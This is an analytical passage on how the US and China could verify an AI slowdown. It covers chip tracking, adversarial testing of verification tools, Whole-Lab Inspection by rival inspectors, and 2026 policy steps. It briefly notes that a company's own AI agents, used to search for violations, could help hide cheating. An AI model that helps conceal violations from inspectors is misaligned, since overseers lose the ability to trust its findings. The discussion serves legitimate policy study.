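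Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if all new chips go to monitored sites, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That is a strong reason to start tracking chip production well before any limit applies. Tracking is also useful without a treaty. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes ways to check where exported chips are, who owns them and how they are used. IAPS thinks governments could introduce all of these checks in about a year.

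The technical methods also need testing by people who are trying to defeat them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a team of these testers with technical authority over the test plan, and for the team to publish failures as well as successes. Without such tests, two governments could rely on equipment that one of them already knew how to fool.

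### Could human inspectors start at once?

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments do not need to wait for new technology. They propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment, and read, but not change, messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. Companies already keep many of these records, so the inspectors would need permission more than new equipment.

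Inspectors with this much access could enforce more precise rules than a FLOP limit. They could find the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether AI systems are designing their successors. They could also allow further training for medical uses but not for general ability. The number of people to watch also seems manageable, since the MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

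The drawback is that each government would see its rival's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that leading laboratories already leak, because staff change jobs and spies can bribe employees or break into networks. They are probably right that no laboratory could keep everything from a determined state, but permission to read everything every day would reveal more than the theft of a few methods. As with any agreement to share research, the country that is ahead would give away more, and permanently.

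The inspectors would also rely heavily on records kept by the company under inspection. Choussat and Khoja suggest that the inspectors could search for violations using either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. Using the company's agents would be risky if its government were helping it cheat. A fake set of logs might fool the inspectors for a while, although staff on the same floor would make a large deception difficult.

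A more serious gap is that an inspector in a company's offices cannot see a secret government laboratory elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan would also need chip tracking, based on manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They are confident that this would reveal any large project, but researchers have yet to trace millions of chips to an owner, which suggests that it would take some time. Whole-Lab Inspection could therefore slow known companies quite quickly, but it could not initially assure either government that the other had no hidden project.

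Choussat and Khoja compare the task to counting nuclear warheads, which American and Russian inspectors did for more than two decades. But a warhead is much easier to recognize than a forbidden experiment, and counting warheads did not teach inspectors how to build better ones. Under Coe and Vaynman's argument, access can replace missing technology only if both governments can tolerate revealing that much to inspectors. A government that cannot would have to wait for methods that protect its secrets, or accept a limit that it cannot fully check.

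### Where governments and laboratories stand

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to Choussat and Khoja. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This arrangement resembles Whole-Lab Inspection, except that the evaluators would not work for a rival government.

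The United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. These steps resemble the early stages of the MIRI draft, in which governments talk and exchange information but do not yet limit anything.

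President Trump has said that the United States will not slow down. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor at each company, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Neither these auditors nor the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would give China its own way to check whether American companies had slowed down.
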